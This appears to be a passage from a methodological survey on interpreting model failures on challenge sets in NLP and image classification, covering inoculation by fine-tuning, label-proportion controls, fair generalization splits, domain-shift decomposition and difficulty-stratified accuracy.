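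The errors support this conclusion. Despite its name, the word-overlap test makes the two sentences less alike, because it adds a phrase to only one of them. Wrong "neutral" answers rose from 38.5% to 83.2% of the errors made by BiLSTM, a simple baseline model. On the negation test, Naik and colleagues expected more wrong "contradiction" answers, but again found more wrong "neutral" ones. The extra words seem to have caused the errors regardless of their meaning. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that newer models still lost about 20 points when "and true is true" appeared once in the hypothesis, but recovered as the phrase was repeated. A failure of reasoning would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

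The results for spelling and length are harder to interpret. Giving ESIM access to individual letters did not help it adapt to misspellings, which suggests that the weakness goes beyond how it represents words. For length mismatch, ESIM's initial gap was only 2.5 points, so its failure to close that gap is weak evidence of a fundamental problem.

#### Adversarial SQuAD

The sixth set tests reading comprehension. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph, and its F1 score measures how well those words match the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made it in four steps:

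1. Change names, numbers or other important words in the question, so that the new sentence will not answer it.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. Combine the two into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gives the answer, John Elway, and the added sentence is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean once the sentence was added.

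The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang chose the distracting sentence that hurt each model most. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from choosing the worst of several attempts. With one distracting sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

Liu and colleagues used this random version. Fine-tuning a model called BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. The results for a second model, QANet, were similar.

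### Closing the gap without learning the skill

The numerical-reasoning test illustrates how a model can pass without the skill it is supposed to need. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, far too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules are enough to label most of the test correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
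2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

Together they get 6,233 of 7,596 pairs right, or 82%, without comparing any numbers. (Naik and colleagues' account of how they built the pairs implies that "premise" and "hypothesis" should be the other way round in these rules. One of the two papers has probably swapped them, which doesn't affect the total.)

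The rules may also explain why MNLI accuracy fell. Most MNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule to them would label most of them contradictions and be correct on about a third. Even a partial shift toward this behavior would lower accuracy considerably.

The three labels are equally common in this test, so balanced labels are no protection against such clues. The evaluator also has to test the inoculated model on examples built differently from the ones it trained on. Several researchers have done this, with mostly discouraging results:

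- Naik and colleagues retrained BiLSTM on MNLI plus copies containing "and false is not true". Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, nearly its ordinary accuracy. With "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%.
- Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences, which raised its F1 from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, it scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 before retraining. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.
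- McCoy and colleagues tested their retrained BERT on another set of high-overlap pairs. Training on HANS-like examples helped a great deal with short pairs but only modestly with long ones.

In these cases, it can still be right to conclude that the training data had a gap. But the gap may be as narrow as one odd phrase, and filling it may have no practical value. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) notes that many attempts to add one kind of example improve accuracy only on that kind. A common response is to vary the examples more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), for instance, randomises the position of the distracting sentence and uses a wider range of fake answers.

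#### Number ranges and sentence structure

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) based a method on this criticism in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They generated NLI pairs from templates, balanced the labels, used separate templates for training and testing, and then varied one property at a time.

In their numerical test, BERT seemed to succeed after training on about 10,000 examples. By the original reasoning, this meant that MNLI had a blind spot and BERT could do the task. They then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new pairs in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 30 to 49, so BERT could have memorised which number is larger in each pair.

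Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. Their result shows that it had not learned a general rule from this data. It does not show whether BERT could learn one from more varied numbers, because training on a narrow range does little to favour the general rule over a memorised list.

Their other test involved rewording, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before inoculation, BERT got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2% of the contradictions. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right and handled verbs that were not in those examples well. But it did worse on complex sentences when trained on simple ones than when trained on complex ones. Testing on a single held-out property is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a skill.

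### Skewed labels

The method's chief weakness is its dependence on label proportions. Liu and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning examples have roughly balanced labels.

The antonym test violates this assumption completely. Naik and colleagues made its 3,295 pairs by replacing a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and labelled every pair "contradiction". A model that learned to always answer "contradiction" would score 100% on the antonym test and about a third on MNLI. Liu and colleagues left the test out of their main analysis for this reason. A perfect score would also be suspicious, because only 86 of 100 sampled pairs were accepted as contradictions by at least two of three annotators.

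Liu and colleagues expect skewed labels to lower the score on the original test set, but skewed labels may not have that effect. In the word-substitution set of Glockner and colleagues, 87% of the pairs are contradictions, and the two sentences in each pair differ by only a word or short phrase. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, report that ESIM's accuracy is 88.5% on SNLI and 68.7% on this set. A model that learned to answer "contradiction" whenever two sentences are almost identical would score about 87%, closing 94% of the gap. Its SNLI score would barely change, because few SNLI pairs are almost identical. Fine-tuning would seem to have fixed a blind spot, although the model would have learned nothing about words.

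A label missing from the challenge set can also distort the result. The negated pairs of Geiger and colleagues are half entailment and half neutral, with no contradictions. After inoculation, ESIM scored 96.2% on them, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. If ESIM had only stopped answering "contradiction", it would have lost about a third of its correct answers and scored about 59%. The actual score is close to that, so a change in label preference is a plausible explanation, and recall for each label would confirm it or rule it out. BERT, trained on the same pairs, lost almost nothing on SNLI.

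Recent language models can also have strong label preferences. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) measures how far models lean towards one answer when they classify program code as vulnerable or safe, and reports values from −85.5 to +94.8 points. Before inoculation, correcting the predicted probabilities for label proportions shows how much of the gap such a preference can explain.

### Controls

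Three controls make the result easier to interpret. The first and third have published precedents. The second is a proposal.

#### Balanced samples

Researchers should give the fine-tuning examples the same label proportions as the original training data, and report recall for each label before and after fine-tuning. Equal numbers of each label are usually close enough for NLI. If the challenge set lacks a label, researchers can write some examples that have it. For the antonym test, pairs that replace a word with a synonym could supply entailments. Rozen and colleagues balanced their labels and still found a failure to generalise, so this control works best with held-out templates.

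#### Permuted labels

Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same examples with randomly shuffled labels provides a control. The copy trains on the same sentences and the same label proportions, but the labels no longer depend on the sentences, so any improvement cannot come from learning the task.

Suppose 70% of the examples in a challenge set are contradictions, and inoculation raises accuracy from 45% to 88%. If the copy fine-tuned on shuffled labels reaches 70% by always answering "contradiction", then label proportions alone could produce 25 of the 43 points. In the antonym test, all the labels are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. Both copies would score equally well, which correctly shows that the result is not evidence about antonyms.

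Random labels can also teach the model mistakes and push its accuracy below the starting point, so it is best to measure the gain from the starting accuracy or the shuffled-label accuracy, whichever is higher, and to average over several shuffles. The control also does not detect clues such as "more than", because shuffling breaks the link between clue and label too. Researchers use a similar comparison with probes, small classifiers that test what information a model's internal representations contain. Geiger and colleagues, for example, compare their probes with control probes of this kind.

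#### Held-out templates

Researchers can check for memorisation by keeping some templates, phrases or number ranges out of the fine-tuning examples and reporting accuracy on them separately. Geiger and colleagues kept the substituted words in their training pairs out of their test pairs, so BERT's 90.0% accuracy cannot come from memorising word pairs. It also helps to include a baseline that receives only part of the input. On the logic tests of Richardson and colleagues, a hypothesis-only model averaged 49.3%, compared with 34.6% for always giving the most common label. The hypotheses therefore contained some clues to the label, but far too few to explain BERT's 98.0% after inoculation.

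### When the model fails to adapt

A model may fail to improve because it received too few examples. In the experiment by Rozen and colleagues, BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well on numerical pairs. Someone who stopped at 1,000, the maximum in the original study, would probably have diagnosed a weakness in the model. If a plot of accuracy against the number of examples is still rising at the largest number tested, the experiment has not shown that the model can't adapt.

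Training may also stop too early. Accuracy on the original development set is unlikely to improve while the model trains on challenge examples, and if it never improves, training ends after five epochs. With 100 examples in batches of 32, that is only 20 updates, and with a low learning rate the model may hardly change. Measuring accuracy on the fine-tuning examples is a simple way to check. If the model still gets many of them wrong, it needs a higher learning rate or more training before anyone can attribute the failure to its design. If it gets them all right but fails on the challenge test, it has memorised them, and more or better examples might help.

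A third possibility is that the model lacks information that the examples require. Geiger and colleagues trained ESIM on their negated pairs, without SNLI. The same design scored 98.0% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text, and 35.5% when it started with random ones. Because the test words were absent from the training pairs, the version with random representations could not have learned that flowers are plants.

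A diagnosis of model weakness is more convincing when the model's design explains the failure. Richardson and colleagues found that DA could not master sentences such as "John is taller than Gordon". Because DA ignores word order, no number of examples would teach it to distinguish this sentence from "Gordon is taller than John".

### When the original score falls

A fall in the original score may mean that the two datasets conflict. It may also result from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while training on something new. The method as first described makes forgetting more likely, because Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. A high learning rate can improve that score while harming performance on other data.

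Richardson and colleagues instead chose the model with the best average score on both test sets, which they call "lossless inoculation". They tested eight sets on logic and word meaning, using 50 to 3,000 examples. BERT's accuracy rose to about 98% on these sets and fell only 1.3 points on MNLI, compared with 5.9 points for ESIM and 6.7 for DA. Results varied with the learning rate and, for BERT, with the random seed, so the search was important. Versions of the models with lower average scores often lost their ability to do the original task. The loss on the original task therefore depends on the model and the training settings as well as on the challenge set.

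Adversarial SQuAD gives another reason for caution. BiDAF lost 7% on ordinary SQuAD after fine-tuning on distracting sentences alone. When Jia and Liang trained it from scratch on both ordinary and altered paragraphs, its score on the ordinary ones fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. The amounts of data and training details differed, but the model can clearly learn from both kinds of paragraph without scoring much lower on the ordinary ones, so most of the 7% loss is probably forgetting.

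If the score on the original set falls, a sensible follow-up is to train on a mixture of original and challenge examples. If the model then does well on both sets, the conflict between them was avoidable. The sets may still follow different labelling rules, because a model that can tell them apart by their vocabulary could apply a different rule to each. If the score on one set always falls as the other rises, it is worth rechecking a sample of labels from both.

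Fine-tuning on a few challenge examples can still make a pretrained model much less accurate on other data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had already learned to check statements against tables, on 100 to 300 altered examples. Accuracy improved on the altered test examples and fell on the original test sets. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports a more severe case. An image model's average accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and similar defects fell from 63.0% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, a small set of difficult photographs. After fine-tuning on sketches, models averaged between 10.5% and 60.9% on the defective pictures, depending on the training method. An evaluator who retested only the original and challenge sets would miss these losses on defective pictures,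 so a third test set is worth including.

### Larger and more recent models

Fine-tuning large language models is more expensive, and some are available only through an interface that does not allow it. One substitute is to put a few challenge examples in the prompt. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried both approaches on programming tasks, which are not classification but raise the same question. They rewrote programs from four benchmarks to make them more complex without changing the programs' behavior. The performance of 13 models fell by an average of 35.2% relative to their original scores. With a rewritten example in the prompt, the average drop was 41.0%.

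They also fine-tuned two of the smaller models on 106,000 rewritten programs, but an average drop of 17% remained. Inoculation normally uses far fewer examples, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the remaining drop. Unfamiliarity does not explain the size of the drops well either. Models lost the least on a task from the benchmark whose programs had changed the most, as measured by the model's internal representations, and lost 41.5% on the one whose programs had changed the least. Four benchmarks are too few to be sure of this, and the fine-tuned models had at most 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, lost only 7.3% without any fine-tuning.

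A model that fails with examples in its prompt might still learn from the same examples through fine-tuning, so the two methods may lead to different diagnoses. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that GPT-4, when given no examples, scored 85.6% on standard NLI pairs and 54.3% on pairs built around negation. With other prompts, its score on the negation pairs ranged from 49.7% to 67.3%, so the size of the gap depended partly on the prompt.

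Fine-tuning on very few examples can also make a model worse, even when fine-tuning on more would improve it. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that control a physical machine using camera images. After training on 1,000 images, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as before, and its error on turns rose by 15%. With more data, the error on turns fell below its starting level, and the reaction to darkened images weakened but remained stronger than before fine-tuning. The reaction weakened partly because the model relied less on the image, so a test of whether the model still uses its input should accompany the accuracy figures.

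## Making sure the training data could have taught the task

Fine-tuning can show that a model is able to handle diagnostic examples once it has trained on some, but not whether it should have handled them without that training. Several rules may fit the original training data equally well and disagree only on the diagnostic set, so a model that fails there may have learned a different rule from the one the evaluator had in mind. A stricter approach is to count a failure against the model only if the original training data determined the right answer.

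Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turned this idea into a definition that a dataset can provably meet. It applies to tasks that a program can solve by combining small parts into larger ones. Arithmetic is an example, since the value of (2 + 3) × 4 depends on the sum in brackets being 5, but not on which numbers were added to get 5.

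### A fair split

The definition represents such a task as a composition tree. Each leaf has a list of possible values, such as the words that can fill one position in a sentence. Every other node has a function that computes its value from the values of the nodes directly below it, and the value at the root is the answer.

A simple baseline learner knows the shape of the tree but not the functions. It works as follows:

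1. For each training example, it receives the correct value at every node, including the root.
2. At each node, it memorises which output went with which combination of inputs.
3. For a new example, it starts at the leaves and looks up the memorised output at each node until it reaches the root.

A split into training and test data is fair if this learner solves the task perfectly. It does so whenever each possible combination of inputs to every node occurs in at least one training example. The learner can then answer unseen examples by reusing what it memorised about their parts.

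Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight sentences of logic. T means true, F means false, ¬ reverses a value, and ε leaves it unchanged. "A ⇒ B" means "if A, then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Set | Sentence | Value of right-hand side | Value of whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
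| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The four training sentences apply both ¬ and ε to both T and F, and include all four combinations of values around ⇒. To evaluate "T ⇒ ¬T", the learner looks up ¬T, which it memorised as F from "F ⇒ ¬T". It then looks up T ⇒ F, which it memorised as F from "T ⇒ εF". At least four training sentences are needed, because each covers only one of the four combinations.

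The intermediate values are essential because both training sentences that apply ¬ or ε to T begin with F, and any sentence of the form "F ⇒ …" is true. A learner given only the value of each whole sentence would have no evidence of what ¬ does to T, so it could only guess the value of "T ⇒ ¬T".

### Fair datasets for language inference

Geiger and colleagues built their NLI datasets from a single sentence pattern, with four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" and "no") and 100 words for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb position. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock".

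All the difficulty is in the logic. Different nouns or verbs count as unrelated, so a model doesn't need to know what they mean. It has to learn how quantifiers and negation affect the relation between two phrases. For example, since dogs are animals, "every animal eats" entails "some dog eats". If the quantifiers are swapped, the entailment reverses, and "every dog eats" entails "some animal eats". A fair training set must show each pair of quantifiers with every relation that the phrases after them can have.

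The tree covers more than 10²⁶ examples, and a theorem prover supplied the labels. For the hardest version of the task, the researchers limited the training data to the minimum variety that fairness requires. They then sampled 500,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and confirmed that the baseline learner solved the task perfectly.

Plain random sampling would have made the test useless, because more than 99% of the adjective–noun and adverb–verb phrases would have been unrelated to their counterparts in the other sentence. The researchers therefore first made four relations equally common among these phrases. Even then, 98% of the sentence pairs were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored 98%. They sampled again to make the three labels equally common, which reduced that score to 33%.

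The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. All six models also trained on the intermediate relations between phrases, as the definition requires.

| Model | How it combines the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the words of each, ignoring order | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | Builds up each sentence along its own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
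| LSTM encoder | Processes each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | Also compares words across the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | Builds up both together along the composition tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | Same, with a more flexible combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The four general-purpose models failed even though the training data was sufficient, and doubling the size of their word representations made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' design. The task requires comparing two sentences phrase by phrase, but CBoW, TreeNN and the LSTM encoder compress each sentence into one list of numbers before comparing them. The attention LSTM can compare words, but it can't combine those comparisons into larger ones.

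These scores are even worse than they look because the dataset allows a shortcut. Entailments always contain an even number of negative expressions and contradictions an odd number, so a program that counted the negatives and never answered "neutral" would score 67%, well above the average of any general-purpose model in the table. A fair split guarantees that the training data supports the right solution, but a model can still get much of the score by using a shortcut.

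Later work contradicted the finding that only specially built models succeed. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) report that an ordinary BERT classifier scored 88.5% on the hardest split, while a BiLSTM scored 46.3%. They also swapped parts of each model's internal state between examples to test whether its answers changed as the composition tree predicts. BERT's answers partly did, but the BiLSTM's did not. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of English text, while the BiLSTM started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether BERT's design or its pretraining made the difference.

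### Fair to which learner?

The definition of a fair test depends on the baseline learner, which is given the tree. A network has to discover both the tree and the functions, and many other structures may fit the same data. Its failure on a fair test therefore shows that it lacks the baseline's built-in assumptions, not that it can't reason. That may be exactly what someone choosing between designs needs to know, but it is a weaker claim than the word "fair" suggests.

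Whether a test is fair can depend on what knowledge the learner has built in. Geiger and colleagues judge an earlier test by Veldhoen and Zuidema to be unfair because it held out every pair that is equivalent under De Morgan's laws, such as "not all dogs bark" and "some dogs do not bark". A learner that memorises a separate rule for each pair of quantifiers can't learn these cases from the remaining data. But the rules for "no" and "not every" follow from those for "some", "every" and "not", as Geiger and colleagues explain in an appendix. A learner with that knowledge built in would need fewer examples, so the test might be fair to it.

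Proofs of fairness are rarely possible for natural language because they require an agreed tree, a complete list of the values at each node and a label for every phrase. MNLI has none of these. A few of its training pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut, but nobody can prove that they determine the right answer for every construction in HANS. A pretrained model's training data also includes a vast body of text that the evaluator usually can't inspect.

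### Training a comparison model on the target distribution

When a proof isn't feasible, the evaluator can instead train a second model of the same design on data from the target distribution and test it on the diagnostic set. If the second model scores high, the design can do the task given suitable data, and the original gap came from shift. If it also scores low, the set is hard for that kind of model, at least with that amount of data. This experiment needs a full training set, unlike fine-tuning on a few examples.

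Let A(P→Q) be the accuracy on Q of a model trained on P. Then

performance gap = A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q)] + [A(P→P) − A(Q→Q)].

The first bracket is the loss from training on the wrong distribution. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two tasks for models trained on the right one. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the brackets the target drop and the in-domain difference. They describe four cases with made-up scores:

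| Case | A(P→P) | A(P→Q) | A(Q→Q) | Performance gap | Loss from shift | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Observed | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 |
| No challenge | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 |

The "classic" and "observed" cases have the same 15-point gap. But in the "observed" case, the original model does better on the target data than a model trained on it, so more target data would be a poor remedy. In the "unobserved" case, the model scores 15 points higher on the new data, which hides that suitable training would have added another 5.

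To find out how common these cases are, Calderon and colleagues ran 21 models through more than 14,000 changes of domain in seven language tasks. For NLI, they used five sections of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, with 50,000 training examples each, so that every section could serve as source or target. A large performance gap often reflected a harder target domain. They also concluded that challenge sets tend to exaggerate how badly models cope with ordinary changes of domain.

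The loss from shift in this formula includes the effects of different labelling rules and label proportions as well as unfamiliar inputs, because a model trained on the target data also learns the target's rule and proportions. If a diagnostic set follows stricter labelling rules than the original data, the comparison model may score high for that reason alone, so it helps to check the labels first.

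### The comparisons in WILDS

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues for studying naturally occurring shifts, gives practical advice on choosing the comparison. One of its tasks is finding heads of wheat in photographs. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. A model could therefore still score lower on the North American images even if all its training images came from there.

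The benchmark's builders discuss five comparisons:

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target data | Target data | Needs as much target data as original data |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and target data | Target data | One model has to fit both, which may lower its score |
| Train-to-train | Original data | Original data | Ignores differences in difficulty |
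| Average | Original data | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Random split | Both, shuffled together | Both, shuffled together | Ignores differences in difficulty |

None of the ten datasets had enough target data for test-to-test. *WILDS* therefore uses mixed-to-test where it can, replacing some of the original training examples with target examples so that the training set stays about the same size. This raised accuracy on the target wheat images from 49.6% to 63.3%, and accuracy in the worst region for satellite photographs from 32.3% to 48.6%.

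Koh and colleagues take such results as a sign that harder test sets did not cause the low scores. In the wheat result, the shift lowered the score by about 14 points, but we would need the same model's score on the European images to tell whether the North American ones are as easy. Among the medical and scientific datasets, the largest gap is 22.9 points, on tissue images from a new hospital. That gap comes from a train-to-train comparison, so harder test images could account for some of it.

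Target training doesn't always help. The same researchers studied models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training only on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences in performance. The researchers suggest that the data was noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. More data of the same kind would not have solved that problem.

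### CIFAR-10.2

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of images made by repeating the process that had produced the image collection CIFAR-10. Models did noticeably worse on the new images, but there are only about 2,000, too few to train a good comparison model.

For *Harder or Different?* (2020), Lu, Nott and colleagues repeated the process again with different annotators and also collected a training set. Their dataset, CIFAR-10.2, has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images from the same source as CIFAR-10. An evaluator can therefore train one model on each dataset and test both models on both test sets.

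Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 that scored 83% on its own test set, 71% on CIFAR-10.1 and 69% on CIFAR-10.2. The 83% is not a fair baseline for a model trained on CIFAR-10.2, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and CIFAR-10.2 has only 10,000. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on a random 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 images.

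#### A reference model trained on neither dataset

Another way round the problem is to use a model trained on neither collection. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and limited their answers to the ten CIFAR classes. Their training gave them no advantage on either test set. They still did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but the drop was smaller than for models of similar accuracy trained on CIFAR-10.

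Miller and colleagues conclude that the gap comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images, and they say this agrees with Lu and colleagues. The two papers share two authors, so the agreement isn't fully independent. People do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its reproductions, so "harder" means harder for current models. How much of the gap is attributed to each cause also depends on the reference model. Two CLIP models, which learned from images with captions, followed the pattern of the CIFAR-trained models more closely than the ImageNet classifiers did.

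Language models allow the same check without extra training. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how well models predict the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards. Trained models had smaller errors on cases resembling their training data than on other cases. Language models that were only prompted, not trained for the task, also had smaller errors on those cases, which suggests that the familiar cases were also simpler. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the judgments may have been in the language models' own training data.

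### What can distort the comparison

#### Training-set size

A model trained on a small diagnostic collection may score poorly because it has too few examples. Suppose the original model, trained on 100,000 examples, scores 90% on its own test set and 65% on the diagnostic set, while a comparison model trained on 2,000 diagnostic examples scores 70% on the diagnostic set. Under the formula, shift accounts for 5 points of the 25-point gap and difficulty for 20. If the original model is retrained on only 2,000 of its examples and scores 78% and 60% on the same two test sets, the training sets are equal in size, and shift accounts for 10 points of the 18-point gap and difficulty for 8.

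Matching the sizes this way is easy, since it only requires discarding data. Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10 and found that smaller training sets lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 together, in a highly regular way. If possible, the evaluator should repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the difference in difficulty shrinks steadily as both training sets grow, its main cause may be a shortage of data.

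#### Label noise

Wrong labels in the diagnostic set make it look harder. If 5% of the labels in a ten-class test set are wrong, a model that recognises 90% of the images will score only about 86%. Training on target data cannot recover those points unless the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. Wrong labels in the target's training data can also weaken the comparison model, and a model trained on cleaner data from elsewhere might then beat it.

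This is a real possibility for CIFAR-10.2. *Deephys* (2023) compared how individual units in a network respond to different datasets, and found that they responded to much the same features in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. But its examples of confused classes included many mislabelled and difficult images from CIFAR-10.2.

To find wrong labels, an evaluator can start with the images on which several networks agree with each other but not with the label. Şimşek and colleagues warn that the networks can also be wrong in such cases. Their networks tended to call a plane over the sea a ship, because ships usually have the sea behind them. Someone therefore has to look at the images. The evaluator can then remove the mislabelled images and rescore every model.

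#### Clues in the diagnostic set

A comparison model can also score too high, because training on the diagnostic distribution lets it learn any clues there. The formula then counts the resulting gain as loss from shift. For example, on the numerical stress test or Glockner and colleagues' word-substitution set, the comparison model could exploit the same shortcuts as an inoculated model.

The comparison model therefore needs the same controls, including a hypothesis-only baseline and held-out templates. For artificial sets like that of Geiger and colleagues, it also helps to score the simplest rules that use the labels' known regularities, such as counting negatives. If the comparison model does no better than these rules, its score is weak evidence of whether the original model could have learned the skill.

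## Comparing performance at equal difficulty

A classifier may score low on a diagnostic set simply because the set contains more hard examples than the original test set. Training a comparison model on target data can reveal this, but it needs a full training set and gives one figure for all the examples together. A cheaper method scores the difficulty of each example and compares accuracy on examples that are equally hard:

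1. Choose a reference group, such as people or a collection of models, and score every example in both sets by how often the group gets it wrong.
2. Keep the tested classifier out of the group. If its own errors decided the scores, it would do well on "easy" examples and badly on "hard" ones by definition.
3. Sort the examples into a few bins by difficulty, with the same limits for both sets.
4. Calculate the classifier's accuracy in each bin, separately for each set, and plot it against difficulty.

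A classifier's characteristic curve plots its accuracy against example difficulty. If the curve is the same on both test sets, the mix of easy and hard examples accounts for the whole accuracy gap. If the curve is lower on the diagnostic set, the classifier is less accurate there even at equal difficulty, so the mix can't be the only cause.

Narrow bins group examples of similar difficulty, but each bin contains fewer examples. If a diagnostic set of 200 examples is split evenly into five bins, each has 40, and the 95% interval for an accuracy of 70% extends about 14 points either way.

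### Splitting accuracy by difficulty

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues derive the method from the definition of accuracy. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing example x from a test set, and R(x) the probability that the classifier gets it right. Then

accuracy = Σ_x p(x) R(x).

Each example has one difficulty level h, so p(x) = p(h) p(x|h). Here p(h) is the share of examples at that level, and p(x|h) is the probability of drawing x from among them. Grouping the examples by level gives

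accuracy = Σ_h p(h) [Σ_x p(x|h) R(x)] = Σ_h p(h) A(h),

where A(h) is the accuracy at level h, one point on the characteristic curve. Label proportions and class recalls combine in the same way.

Suppose 80% of the original set is easy and 20% hard, while the diagnostic set is 40% easy and 60% hard. In both sets, the classifier gets 95% of the easy examples and 60% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88% on the original set and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 74% on the diagnostic set. Because accuracy at each difficulty level is the same in both sets, the difficulty mix accounts for the entire 14-point drop.

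If the classifier instead gets 90% of the easy diagnostic examples and 50% of the hard ones right, its accuracy is 66% and the gap is 22 points. If we change the mix first, it accounts for 14 points and the lower curve for 8. If we change the curve first, the mix accounts for 16 points and the curve for 6. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points for the mix and 7 for the curve.

The mix of easy and hard examples can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. Suppose a second classifier gets 90% of easy examples and 70% of hard ones right. It would score 86% on the original set, 2 points below the first classifier's 88%, and 78% on the diagnostic set, 4 points above the first classifier's 74%.

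*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that a change in the difficulty mix can change one model's lead over another on the whole set by at most L × W. L is the steepest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty, and W is the average distance that examples must move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. In the example, with easy at 0 and hard at 1, 40% of the examples move the full distance, so W is 0.4. The lead changes by 15 points between easy and hard, so L is 15 and the limit is 6 points, which equals the actual change from 2 points ahead to 4 behind.

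### When the original accuracy can be recovered

If the examples within each level follow the same distribution in both sets, the two characteristic curves are equal. An evaluator who knows the original difficulty mix can then calculate the original accuracy from the diagnostic results. In the first case above, this means weighting 95% and 60% by 80/20 instead of 40/60, which gives 88%.

A diagnostic set meets the condition if its builder draws additional hard examples at random from the original source. It usually fails the condition if the builder writes new examples or picks a particular kind of hard example. HANS fails it because its sentences come from templates.

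The method also needs examples at every level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues found that eight of 25 popular language model benchmarks had no examples across a stretch of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In one of them, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the largest such gap covered 16.5% of the scale. A change in accuracy confined to a gap might not affect the score, however many times the test is repeated.

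#### Tests on images

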